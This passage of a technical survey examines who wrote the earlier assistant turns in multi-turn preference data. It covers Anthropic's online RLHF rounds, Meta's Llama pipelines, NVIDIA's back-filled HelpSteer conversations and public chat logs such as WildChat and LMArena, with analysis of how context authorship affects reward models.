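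Online training usually means continuously updating one model on data it is generating. Anthropic instead trained a new model in each round, starting again from the context-distilled model, so one week's policy didn't inherit the previous week's weights. The earlier policy influenced the new one only through the text of its replies, which became pairs for the new reward model and contexts for both the reward model and the new policy. This between-round influence extended to the reinforcement learning stage, which OpenAI's account of ChatGPT doesn't establish for its own models.

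The team deployed successive models mainly to get better replies, rather than better contexts. Reward models become less reliable at high scores because they have seen few excellent replies, and a policy trained to score well should supply more of them. RLHF risked making the output less varied, so the team deployed snapshots from different rounds and points in training together. Reply quality rose from the base tranche to the online tranche according to Anthropic's final reward model, although that model had trained on all three tranches. It predicted the workers' choices with 74 percent accuracy on base data, 70 percent on rejection-sampling data and 67 percent on online data, as one would expect if the two replies in a pair were getting harder to tell apart.

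### The equal-size experiment

Workers clearly preferred the online models to those trained on static data. But the online models had about 20 percent more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They trained one reward model and policy on the base tranche's 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, and another pair, with the same settings, on about 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from each of the three tranches. Workers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

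The experiment shows that data from later models is better when the number of comparisons is the same. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the contexts, because the two datasets differed in several ways.

- In the mixture, two thirds of the pairs contained better replies, from rejection sampling or RLHF models.
- The earlier assistant turns in those conversations came from the same improved sources, and users' messages responded to them.
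- Each policy practised on prompts from its own dataset, so the two policies also saw different contexts during reinforcement learning.
- The group of workers changed over the project. Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, and mention this as a complication for judging online training.

A developer could separate the first two by having the later models write new pairs of replies to the base contexts and collecting new labels for them. If the ordinary online data still did better than this hybrid at equal size, that would suggest the contexts were responsible. An easier test would use only first-turn comparisons from each tranche. These have no earlier assistant turns, so if the mixture kept the same advantage, better replies and different opening questions would be enough to explain it.

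## Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3: conversations with the latest model, cut into single turns

Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), two families of openly downloadable models, in rounds, much as Anthropic did in its online phase. Annotators talked to Meta's newest models, and Meta used the conversations to train the next ones. For Llama 2 alone, Meta collected more than eight times as many comparisons as HH-RLHF contains. It kept the conversations private, so the evidence about who wrote the earlier assistant turns comes from its technical papers.

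### Fourteen weekly batches

An annotator wrote a prompt, read two replies, picked one, and rated on a four-step scale how much better it was. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that Meta sampled the two replies from different variants of the model, with varying degrees of randomness, to make the data more diverse.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, as Meta took on more annotators and they got faster. The last four batches contain 55 percent of the comparisons, so models from late in the project probably wrote most of the data. But Touvron and colleagues don't say which model versions were used for each batch.

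The dialogues average 3.9 turns. A turn here means a user message plus the reply to it, since the same table gives 1.0 for collections of single questions and answers. The last reply in a typical dialogue therefore follows about three earlier assistant turns. Touvron and colleagues write that they deliberately collected more multi-turn samples as the project went on, but the average was 4.4 turns in the first batch, 3.6 in the eighth and ninth, and 4.3 in the last. The examples did get longer, from about 550 tokens to about 1,000.

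Touvron and colleagues don't say outright that they cut each dialogue into several examples, but their figures suggest they did. An exchange (a user message and its reply) averages 266 tokens, and an example averages 799, or about three exchanges. Complete dialogues of 3.9 turns should be nearly four exchanges long. The same table shows a similar gap for HH-RLHF's helpfulness data (2.4 exchanges against 3.0 turns), which Anthropic did split by turn. This is only rough evidence, because earlier turns might be shorter.

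It is also unclear whether the conversation continued from the reply the annotator picked, as it did at Anthropic. This matters most for the safety data. Like Anthropic's red-teamers, Meta's annotators tried to provoke unsafe behaviour, but they picked the safer reply instead of the more harmful one. If the dialogue continued from that reply, Meta's selection rule would not have steered conversations toward more harmful replies the way Anthropic's did. The earlier turns would still contain many unsafe replies, since both replies were unsafe in 35 percent of the safety comparisons.

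### Why annotators got the newest model

A chat model's replies change as it improves, and a reward model trained on older replies becomes less accurate at scoring them. Touvron and colleagues warn that this accuracy "can quickly degrade", so they gathered new comparisons using the latest versions of the chat model before each round of tuning.

Meta cites earlier research for this claim and doesn't report an experiment of its own, but some of its results fit the claim. OpenAssistant's reward model picked the preferred reply in 67.7 percent of HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons but in only 53.8 percent of Meta's, which is little better than chance. Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 63.2 percent on Meta's comparisons and 72.0 percent on HH-RLHF's, so part of the gap between OpenAssistant's scores comes from Meta's pairs being harder to judge. The pairs also became harder over time because,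 as the models improved, annotators more often had to choose between two replies of about equal quality.

The argument is about the replies being scored, but changing the model also changed the contexts, because the newest model wrote a1 and a2 and annotators wrote u2 and u3 in response. Meta also asked for fairly simple prompts at first and more complex ones later, so the change of model is not the only reason early and late contexts differ.

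Meta also trained Llama 2's reward models on conversations in which no Llama model took part. It began with public preference datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, while it waited for its own data. It kept them because it saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. The safety reward model's training data included all of Anthropic's harmlessness data.

### One context's path through the loop

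Meta used RLHF to train five successive chat versions, called V1 to V5. Suppose V2 is the newest, and an annotator asks it about her dense sourdough.

1. **Conversation.** The annotator writes u1, u2 and u3. V2 writes a1 and a2, or V1 writes some of them, because Meta sampled from both the new model and the previous one to check that nothing had got worse.
2. **Storage.** Meta stores the dialogue up to u3, the two candidate replies to it, and the annotator's choice. A new reward model learns from this comparison.
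3. **New replies.** V2, still the most recent model, writes several new replies to the stored context. The old a1 and a2 stay as they were.
4. **Scoring.** The reward model scores the new replies, and Meta keeps the best one.
5. **Update.** V3 trains on the winning reply. Its training starts from the base model, so it inherits V2's text but not V2's weights.
6. **Next round.** V3 goes to the annotators and writes the assistant turns in the next set of conversations.

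Steps 3 to 5 are rejection sampling fine-tuning, the only reinforcement method Meta used up to V4. Only the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the new final replies. Meta trained the smaller models on those replies too.

After V4, Meta added a second stage using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Here the model in training writes the final reply itself, and its weights change before it writes the next batch. Apart from the usual penalty term, training maximises the expected reward

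E[R(g | p)], with p drawn from D and g drawn from π.

The policy π writes a reply g to each prompt p from a fixed dataset D. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 examples, so the policy wrote roughly 100,000 to 200,000 replies in a run, but none of them became the context for another reply in that run.

### Samples from earlier rounds

At first, each version was trained only on samples written by the version before it, so V3 used only V2's. Most abilities improved, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Touvron and colleagues noticed this by reading its output and suspected forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills while learning from new data.

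From then on, Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds, including those used to train V1 and V2. Meta reports that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

After the change, a version could learn directly from the writing of several predecessors. Meta brought back final replies, but Touvron and colleagues don't explain how it paired them with contexts. If each old reply kept its original context, older assistant turns came back too. If Meta instead stored many versions' replies to one shared set of prompts, a reply by V1 could follow an a2 by V3.

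### Llama 3 and the turn-level split

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes more clearly how conversations became examples. In each of six rounds, the team collected new preferences, trained a reward model, fine-tuned a pretrained checkpoint on selected replies, and then applied DPO. It also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better.

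Annotators held conversations with the models and compared two replies at every turn, each from a different model. The team then split each dialogue into one example per turn. Dialogues average 3.8 turns overall, with 4.1 for general English, 3.2 for coding, 1.8 for multilingual data, and 1.6 for reasoning and tool use. General English also supplies 82 percent of the comparisons, so most earlier assistant turns are in ordinary English conversation.

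We can use the bread dialogue to show what the split does. Suppose the third round has produced two chat models, P and Q, with different training mixes. At each turn both models write a reply, and we assume the conversation continues from the one the annotator picks. Her first three messages are the same as before, ending with the seven o'clock deadline. The chosen a3 tells her to mix the dough at eleven the night before. In u4 she asks whether she can shape the loaf before going to bed, and a4 answers.

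| Example | Context, with the author of each assistant turn | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1 | a1, by P | By Q |
| 2 | u1, a1 (P), u2 | a2, by Q | By P |
| 3 | u1, a1 (P), u2, a2 (Q), u3 | a3, by P | By Q |
| 4 | u1, a1 (P), u2, a2 (Q), u3, a3 (P), u4 | a4, by Q | By P |

The annotator wrote every user message. The rejected replies never appear in a context, because nobody answered them.

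The team trained only on pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen reply "better" or "significantly better". If she rated a2 only slightly better than the alternative, example 2 drops out, but a2 remains in the contexts of examples 3 and 4.

The fourth-round model then trains on these contexts in two ways. For supervised fine-tuning, the latest chat model writes 10 to 30 new replies to a stored prompt, and the reward model picks the best. In example 4, the chosen reply replaces a4, while P's and Q's earlier turns stay the same. In later rounds, the team used system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) to steer the tone and format of the new replies, so the final reply could differ in style from the earlier assistant turns. The supervised examples average 536 tokens of context and 310 tokens of final reply.

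For DPO, the team mainly used the newest batches of preference data so that the training text would resemble the current policy's output. The policy doesn't generate any text during DPO because the context and the chosen and rejected replies are all fixed. The reward model trained on usable comparisons from every round so far, so its contexts came from a longer series of models.

P and Q may be specialist models rather than versions of a general chat model. To make a code expert for programming conversations, Meta branched off the main pretraining run and trained the copy on another trillion tokens, mostly of code. A similar branch helped collect data in languages other than English. These experts belong to the same family as the final model but aren't its direct ancestors, so it is slightly inaccurate to call the author of a1 in a coding dialogue "an earlier version" of that model.

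### When an annotator edited the reply

After choosing a reply, a Llama 3 annotator could improve it by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback and asking for a revision. Some examples therefore have three replies, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected.

In the bread dialogue, the annotator might edit a3 to change eleven o'clock to half past ten. If she then writes u4 in response to the edited version, example 4 has an earlier assistant turn with two authors, P and the annotator. If the conversation continues from the original a3, P is the only author of that turn, and the edit affects only the ranking in example 3.

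*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not specify who wrote the earlier assistant turns in ordinary conversations. It gives more detail about tool-use data, where one request can lead to several assistant messages, such as a call to a search engine followed by an interpretation of the results. Annotators compared two candidates for each message and edited one if both had major problems. The dialogue then continued with the chosen or edited message in its context.

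People therefore wrote parts of some earlier assistant messages in the tool-use data. The team presents message-by-message annotation as a departure from its general pipeline, so the tool-use rule doesn't show whether people also wrote parts of earlier messages in other categories. Reasoning and tools together account for only 5.9 percent of the comparisons. The team doesn't report how often annotators edited a reply in any category.

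### What one version passed to the next

In both pipelines, earlier rounds strongly influenced later ones, and the contexts were logged before each training run began. In Llama 3's sixth round, for example, the DPO data came mainly from the best models of earlier rounds.

If V2 often ended its replies by offering to make a timetable, annotators would often accept, and V3 would be trained on more timetable requests. One-step scoring gave V2 no credit for those requests, but such offers could still become more common if annotators liked them or if V3 learned to copy them from V2's samples.

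Stylistic habits can spread the same way. In the early rounds, the Llama 3 team found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its data and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. The team describes most of its training data as model-generated, so these habits probably came from the models themselves. The team doesn't say whether it cleaned the earlier turns of a conversation as well as the final replies.

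Choosing between finished models could also reward steering, as the outer loop of selection described earlier might. This seems unlikely to have had much effect on Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues used reward-model scores to narrow down the candidates at each stage, then had people evaluate the major versions. Those people judged only the final reply, even in multi-turn conversations. Touvron and colleagues list this as a weakness and suggest having models complete a whole task over several turns while people rate the entire experience, a test that could reward steering if it were used to select models.

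It is unclear which model annotators talked to in the first round of Llama 3, because the team describes deploying models for annotation only "after each round". For Llama 2, the first model was presumably the supervised one, which Meta had trained on 27,540 examples written by its annotators.

### Meta's later models

Meta has disclosed less about its later general-purpose models. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a new sequence of light supervised fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning and light DPO. It doesn't specify who wrote the earlier assistant turns in the DPO data or whether the model held whole conversations during reinforcement learning.

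During reinforcement learning, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to filter the prompts, keeping those of medium or high difficulty. The model's current abilities therefore helped determine which contexts it would see next in the same run, even if it had written none of the earlier turns in them.

Stanford CRFM's assessment of Meta, the *Meta Transparency Report*, lists the sources of Llama 4's new human-written data and synthetic data as "Not disclosed". It also quotes Meta's statement that the pretraining data included people's interactions with its assistant, Meta AI. If those interactions include the assistant's replies, Llama 4 was pretrained on replies by earlier Llama models. Llama 2 used no Meta user data.

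Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which presents the first model in the family that followed Llama, reports larger-scale reinforcement learning and health data that more than 1,000 physicians helped curate. It does not discuss preference data or conversation histories.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account, though for a more specialised product. It describes 15 generations of models, starting from Llama 3.1, that play fictional or user-made characters in Meta's messaging apps. Some annotators chatted with a character and judged its replies turn by turn. Others read a finished conversation between the deployed model and a tester or real user, and judged only the final reply. In the second method, an earlier generation of the model had already written the assistant's side of the conversation.

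For each update, Meta rebuilt the rejection-sampling data from the most recent user traffic. Nie and colleagues say this approximates on-policy training, but acknowledge that rejection sampling is fundamentally off-policy. The contexts were recent but still logged. Unlike the Llama 2 team, Meta also tested new generations on live users for a week at a time and measured how much those users engaged, so Li's point about live comparisons applies here.

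## HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3: assistant turns filled in after the user had spoken

Many conversations in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets from NVIDIA, have back-filled assistant turns, meaning they were added after the user turns had been written. Unlike in OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF, the person who wrote u2 in these conversations had not read a1.

### Why NVIDIA removed ChatGPT's messages

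More than 95 percent of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Wang and colleagues wanted companies to be able to use the dataset commercially, but providers of large language models often forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. Keeping ChatGPT's messages, even as context, would therefore have been a legal risk. NVIDIA deleted them and released the dataset under a licence that allows commercial use.

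HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts with two replies each. About 29 percent of the prompts, roughly 3,100, are multi-turn. The mean length is 2.8 turns including the single-turn prompts, so the multi-turn ones must average about seven. If a turn is one message from either side, a typical multi-turn prompt has four user messages and three assistant messages, about as many as a Llama 2 dialogue.

Some of the users' messages still address the original assistant, ChatGPT, by name. NVIDIA told its annotators to ignore any reaction to the name in a reply and to skip prompts that only ChatGPT could answer.

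### A model that works backwards

To fill in the missing assistant replies, NVIDIA fine-tuned a 22-billion-parameter model from its Nemotron-3 family to follow instructions, then taught it to write replies that fit the user's later messages. Language models write from left to right, so a model writing the first reply normally doesn't have access to those messages. NVIDIA therefore listed all the user's messages in the first message of the prompt, marked the assistant's replies as hidden, and asked the model to fill them in so that the whole conversation was coherent. The user's messages then appear again one at a time, and the model answers each in turn.

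The conversations for this training came from HH-RLHF. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user going to a ski resort asks what to expect, then what activities are available. Her third message begins "No, I'm a beginner" and asks what beginners can do. The "No" answers a question in the original second assistant turn, where one of Anthropic's models asked whether she knew anything about skiing or snowboarding. That question is missing when the assistant's side is hidden. Training raised the probability of the original second turn given all three user messages, so the fill-in model learned to write turns that lead up to what the user says next.

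NVIDIA's researchers read some of the model's output, found it wasn't good enough, and added a round of reinforcement learning. They trained the reward model for this stage on OpenAssistant's trees, using the reply from which the conversation continued as the preferred one and one of its siblings as the rejected one. In the monopsony tree, if the conversation continues with the request for regulatory options, answer C is the preferred reply, even though the volunteers had ranked it last.

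### Sixteen candidates for every gap

For each missing turn, the fill-in model wrote 16 candidates, and three other models ranked them.

- The reward model trained on OpenAssistant's trees scored how well a candidate fitted the rest of the conversation.
- A language model trained on users' messages scored how well it led to the next one. For a candidate a in the place of a1, the score is log p(u2 | u1, a), the log-probability of the message the user actually wrote.
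- A reward model trained on HH-RLHF's preferences scored general helpfulness and safety.

The candidate with the best average rank went into the conversation, and the process moved on to the next gap.

The ski-resort dialogue shows how this can work. The candidates and ranks below are invented, and there are three candidates instead of 16.

| Candidate for a2 | Fit with the conversation | Fit with "No, I'm a beginner" | Helpfulness | Average rank |
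|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full list of activities | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| A short list, then a question about whether she has skied before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Only the question | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |

The full list answers u2 best, but the second candidate is chosen because it also leads into u3. This choice fits NVIDIA's aim, which Wang and colleagues describe as a coherent conversation rather than the best possible assistant reply at each turn.

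The fill-in model and two of its three judges were trained at least partly on HH-RLHF, and two of the judges were trained at least partly on OpenAssistant. NVIDIA's contexts therefore contain no ChatGPT writing, but they probably reflect some habits of Anthropic's early models. In the ski-resort example, the assistant tells the user that it loves skiing too.

### What the user was really answering

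The ski-resort dialogue was training material for the fill-in model. Wang and colleagues' example of a finished HelpSteer2 context is a conversation in which the user asks for ways to calm the nerves of Dana, an acquaintance who is about to resign. In the filled-in a1, the assistant recommends listening, being supportive and perhaps trying humour. In u2, the user asks for a joke about people resigning.

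The user's request for a joke came first, and the model then wrote the assistant's suggestion of humour to fit it, so the conversation reads as though the user took up the assistant's idea. ChatGPT's original reply may also have mentioned humour, or the user may have thought of a joke unprompted.

In a real conversation, the user's message depends on what the assistant wrote:

u2 ~ p(u | u1, a1).

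In a back-filled conversation, the replacement a1′ depends on everything the user wrote, including the later messages:

a1′ ~ q(a | u1, u2, u3).

ChatGPT's deleted a1 may well have influenced u2, but a1′ can't have.

Anyone who used these conversations to study how assistants influence people would therefore get cause and effect backwards. It would look to them as if suggesting humour makes users ask for jokes. A user simulator trained on the conversations would probably learn to readily take up whatever the assistant mentions, and a policy trained against this simulator could steer it more easily than it could steer real people.

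The problem is smaller for a policy trained only on the final reply, because it doesn't learn to write turns like a1′. The final reply also depends on the context in the normal way, since the models that wrote the two candidate replies were given a1′ and the annotators saw it when they rated those replies.

NVIDIA told annotators to rate only the final reply. If the start of a conversation made no sense, they had to judge how well the reply handled it. They could also assume that the conversation might continue, so a clarifying question could be the best reply. Annotators could therefore credit a reply for what it might lead to, even though no user ever answers it.

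Wang and colleagues used these contexts to train policies as well as reward models. For DPO, they marked the more helpful reply in each pair as chosen and dropped ties, which left 7,221 pairs. For PPO, the policy wrote its own replies to HelpSteer2's prompts. Both policies were based on Llama 3, so the earlier assistant turns came from another developer's model.

### HelpSteer3 and its 17 authors

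NVIDIA used the same idea for a larger collection. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which annotators wrote feedback on replies and other annotators edited the replies to match that feedback. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added comparisons between the replies.

The preference set has 40,476 samples, nearly four times as many as HelpSteer2 has prompts.

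| Subset | Samples | Mean turns in the context | Source of the users' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 3.2 | WildChat |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | 3.6 | WildChat |
| Code | 8,857 | 3.7 | ShareGPT |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 4.0 | ShareGPT |

WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The code subset covers 14 programming languages, with Python making up 38 percent. The multilingual subset covers 13 languages other than English, and 30 percent of it is in Chinese.

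For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA again removed ChatGPT's messages, but this time it replaced them with messages from the 17 models that also wrote the final replies. Six of these models came from Mistral, four from Google, three from Microsoft, two from IBM, one from Snowflake and one, Nemotron 4 340B, from NVIDIA itself.

These were general chat models, and it is unclear from the description of the method whether they received the user's later messages. If they did, their turns could anticipate the user, as in HelpSteer2. If they didn't, a1′ is a more natural answer to u1, but u2 may not follow from it. A model given only the first two ski-resort questions might list some activities and stop, and the user's "No" would then not be a reply to anything. In both cases, the user had never read a1′.

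Three to five annotators compared each pair of final replies. They saw the new assistant turns but not the ones the user had originally answered. Under the guidelines, they had to watch for contradictions and unwarranted changes of style compared with earlier turns. A reply could therefore lose marks for departing from the style of earlier turns that a different model had written.

### Where the data is used

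NVIDIA uses HelpSteer3 to help train its own models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists it among the data for a generative reward model, which writes an assessment of a reply before scoring it. The other data were synthetic safety examples and a subset of comparisons from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar reward model, trained on HelpSteer3, LMArena data and newer human preferences. NVIDIA used this reward model throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and again in a separate RLHF stage near the end.

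*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the RLHF data from *Nemotron 3 Nano*. The policy writes several replies to each prompt, and the reward model compares every pair. The compared replies are therefore on-policy, but the earlier assistant turns in HelpSteer3's multi-turn prompts were filled in after the user had spoken.

It is less clear whether NVIDIA's newest models still use HelpSteer3. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an RLHF blend similar to that of the earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra, plus newly collected preference data.

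Researchers outside these projects also use the data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests variants of DPO on HelpSteer3 with a small Llama model. *Rufus-Air* considered HelpSteer3 as a source of prompts but chose HH-RLHF instead, because its reward model had trouble reliably scoring replies to the HelpSteer3 prompts. Reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The difficulty may be unrelated to back-filling, since HelpSteer3 also covers a wider range of tasks.

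Back-filled turns can also reach developers who never download a HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues note that the preference datasets Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference draw on several sources, including HelpSteer2. The MUSIC researchers took their training openings from Skywork, so some of those openings may have contained assistant turns that NVIDIA's fill-in model wrote.

### What a smooth context can hide

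A user who writes "No" is often correcting the assistant. Suppose that in the bread dialogue ChatGPT had planned for an evening bake, and the user objected in u3 that the loaf had to go in the oven at 7 a.m. A fill-in model could write an a2 that makes the same mistake, or one that asks whether the evening would suit her. Either would fit u3, but a judge of general helpfulness would probably prefer the question. The user's correction then becomes an ordinary answer, and the final reply no longer has to fix a misunderstanding.

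Deployed assistants often have to recover from misunderstandings, and real conversations with ChatGPT are a good source of examples. Back-filling the assistant turns can remove the original mistake but leave the user's reaction to it.

Code may be a harder case. A user might paste in an error message from running ChatGPT's program. If another model's program has since replaced ChatGPT's, the new program may never produce that error, and the two final replies being compared are then attempts to fix a bug that isn't in the context.

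In the checks NVIDIA reports, researchers read samples of the conversations. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues inspected several conversations and found most coherent, though some contained contradictions or unhelpful assistant turns. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues read about a hundred randomly chosen conversations before annotation began. They concluded that unnatural conversations were too rare to be a major concern, and suggested that a few might make models more robust to ambiguous requests and users' mistakes.

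They don't report how many of the hundred were unnatural. Even if none were, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This kind of check is also better at catching replacements that fit badly than ones that fit well but change the conversation. If a replacement turns a correction into a smooth exchange, a reader who sees only the new version has no reason to object.

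Other results from these projects don't isolate the harm from back-filled turns either. In HelpSteer2, replies to longer conversations were rated slightly less helpful (a correlation of −0.05), but Wang and colleagues think this is because models are worse at follow-up replies. A Llama 3 reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 79.1 percent for the same base model trained on OpenAssistant and 73.9 percent on HH-RLHF. A dataset can evidently be useful despite back-filled turns. But about 71 percent of HelpSteer2's prompts have no earlier assistant turn, and its replies and ratings were better than those in the older datasets.

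Researchers could directly test the effect of back-filling by keeping the user's messages and the two final replies fixed and having annotators compare the replies twice, once after ChatGPT's original turns and once after the replacements. If the preferred reply often changed, especially after messages in which the user corrects the assistant, back-filling would be altering what the reward model learns. ShareGPT and WildChat still contain the original turns, so the test could use the same conversations.

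## Conversations with, or generated by, other models

NVIDIA deleted ChatGPT's side of the conversations it used for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Many developers instead keep the other model's messages, or have models write both sides of the conversation. In either case, the policy trains on contexts it did not write.

### Logs of real conversations

*WildChat* (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from a free website that served 25 models. Visitors could talk to one model or to two side by side.

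The side-by-side part of that site was Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) released the first 33,000 conversations with votes, and LMArena (2025) later released about 140,000 more. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 models, often about their values or controversial subjects, and to rate the replies.

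| Collection | Conversations | Mean turns | Assistant turns that have an earlier one in their context | Authors of the assistant turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 3.5 | 72% | ChatGPT |
| WildChat, first release | 1,039,785 | About 2.5 | 60% | Versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 50% | 25 models |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release | 33,000 | 1.2 | 17% | 20 models |
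| PRISM | 8,011 | 3.4 | 71% | 21 models |

The fourth column is calculated from the third. Only the first assistant turn in a conversation has no earlier one, so if conversations average m turns, the share of assistant turns that follow an earlier one is (m − 1)/m. If a developer applied a turn-level split to all of ShareGPT, nearly three quarters of the examples would contain earlier assistant turns.

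The share of *conversations* with more than one turn is lower. It is about 41 percent in WildChat's first release, and it can't be much above a quarter in the 2023 Arena data, because conversations there average only 1.2 turns and every multi-turn conversation has at least two. All PRISM conversations should be multi-turn, since participants had to continue for at least two turns. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues report the mean number of turns rather than the share.

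Each WildChat conversation is labeled with the OpenAI model that answered. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the assistant turns in the first release. The larger *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025) has 4,743,336 conversations, of which GPT-4o answered 53 percent, GPT-4.1 mini 20 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 18 percent. Datasets built from WildChat can therefore contain quite different assistant turns, depending on the release they used.

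Scripts may also have sent some of the user messages in the newer part of WildChat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge late spikes in daily conversations and in the number of IP addresses, and leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this non-conversational activity. If a script sent u2, nobody had read a1 first.

LMSYS-Chat-1M also records a model name for each conversation. Nearly half of the conversations (490,712) were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that was the site's default. Another 7,304 were with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, so many of the patterns in its replies probably came from ChatGPT.

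Many of the users were testing the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that developers who want better answers keep the users' prompts and have other models write new answers. If a developer regenerates only the last reply, Vicuna's earlier turns stay in the context, but if the developer regenerates every reply, the earlier turns are back-filled, as in HelpSteer. Feuer and Hegde's *WildChat-50M* extends WildChat with replies from more than 50 open-weight models, and the same issue arises whenever one of those models answers a follow-up question that the user had put to GPT.

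ShareGPT's authorship is the least certain of the five. ChatGPT wrote the assistant turns, but it ran on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time. In *AIR*, a study of what makes preference data useful, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their copy "GPT-4-generated". But they identify only 6,206 of its 103,415 entries as refined GPT-4 dialogues, and they trained on 58,674 other entries, reformatted from an older ShareGPT file. GPT-3.5 may well have written many of those.

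### What happens after the first choice

The original Arena sent the user's message to two models, and LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations* stores both models' names and full conversations. If the user sent a second message before voting, each model answered it with its own first reply in its context. The two second replies therefore followed the same user messages (u1 and u2) but different first replies (a1).

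Such a record doesn't fit the triple of context, chosen reply and rejected reply, because there is no single context. It also breaks the cancellation that Rafailov and colleagues describe. The Bradley-Terry formula now compares

r(x_A, y_A) − r(x_B, y_B),

and anything that x_A contributes to the first score is missing from the second. A user who votes for model A after two exchanges may be rewarding its first reply for asking the right question. With a shared context, that reply would get no credit.

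Since May 2025, LMArena has let users continue after voting, with two new models answering the next round. Suppose the user with the dense sourdough prefers model M's a1 to model N's. The new models, P and Q, then both answer u2 with the same context, which includes M's a1. Neither of them wrote that reply, unless the site happened to draw M again.

If she declares a tie or calls both replies bad, P receives M's reply as context and Q receives N's. The two new replies then follow different first turns and, unlike in the original Arena, neither model continues from its own.

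About 70 percent of votes are the first in their session, and the other 30 percent follow at least one earlier vote. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, 17.76 percent of first votes are multi-turn, meaning the user exchanged several messages with the same two models before voting. These two groups make up roughly two fifths of the votes cast through the new interface, though not all of these votes have a shared context.

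This release of Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* contains 128,287 items and covers 53 models. Each record names the two models in the current round and includes the full conversation so far, but the earlier turns may come from several other models. A session identifier and a vote number help trace which models wrote those turns.

LMArena also has some evidence that it matters who wrote the context. Gemini models did worse in later rounds than in first rounds. When the analysts kept only rounds where another Gemini model had written the previous winning reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less still. LMArena suggests that Gemini models do better when the context is mostly Gemini's own writing.

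That may be true, but another explanation is that a user who has just voted for a Gemini reply has shown a liking for Gemini's style, and is more likely to vote for the next one whatever the context. Among other models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined in later rounds, and limiting the context to replies from their own family sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. GPT-4o barely changed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved. A cleaner test would hold the user and the follow-up message fixed and change only who wrote a1.

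In PRISM, up to four models answer the opening message, and the participant rates each reply on a sliding scale. The highest-rated model writes the replies for the rest of the conversation, with ties broken at random. At each later turn, it writes two replies to the same context, sampled with some randomness, and the participant rates both. The conversation presumably continues from the higher-rated reply each time.

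Of PRISM's 27,172 rated exchanges, 19,161 come after the first turn. PRISM compares different models only in the first turn, when there is no earlier assistant turn. Later comparisons are always between two samples from one model, and Kirk and colleagues note that these replies are more alike and their scores closer together. A developer who wants both strong contrasts and long contexts won't find them in the same PRISM example.

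The models' replies are also unusually short, because the researchers told them to use at most 50 words. *PRISM-X* (2026) reuses the data to study personalised fine-tuning, more than two years after these models wrote the assistant turns.

### Dialogues with models in both roles

Logs require human users, and developers have often found it easier to generate the whole conversation. Two copies of ChatGPT wrote UltraChat, a large collection from 2023, with one playing the user and the other the assistant. Capybara, a smaller collection from the same year, was made by expanding single questions into longer conversations. Both served mainly as examples for models to imitate. UltraChat also supplied some of the prompts for UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which several models answer each prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers.

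*InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is a preference dataset of conversations that mix text and images. Models again play both parts, but people judge the results. The conversations started from 15,604 seed questions. At each turn, AI agents proposed ten follow-up questions, of which the pipeline kept one to three, and more than ten answers to each, of which it kept two to four. The conversations form trees, like OpenAssistant's, but they grow much faster. Two questions per round, with three answers to each, give 216 branches after three rounds.

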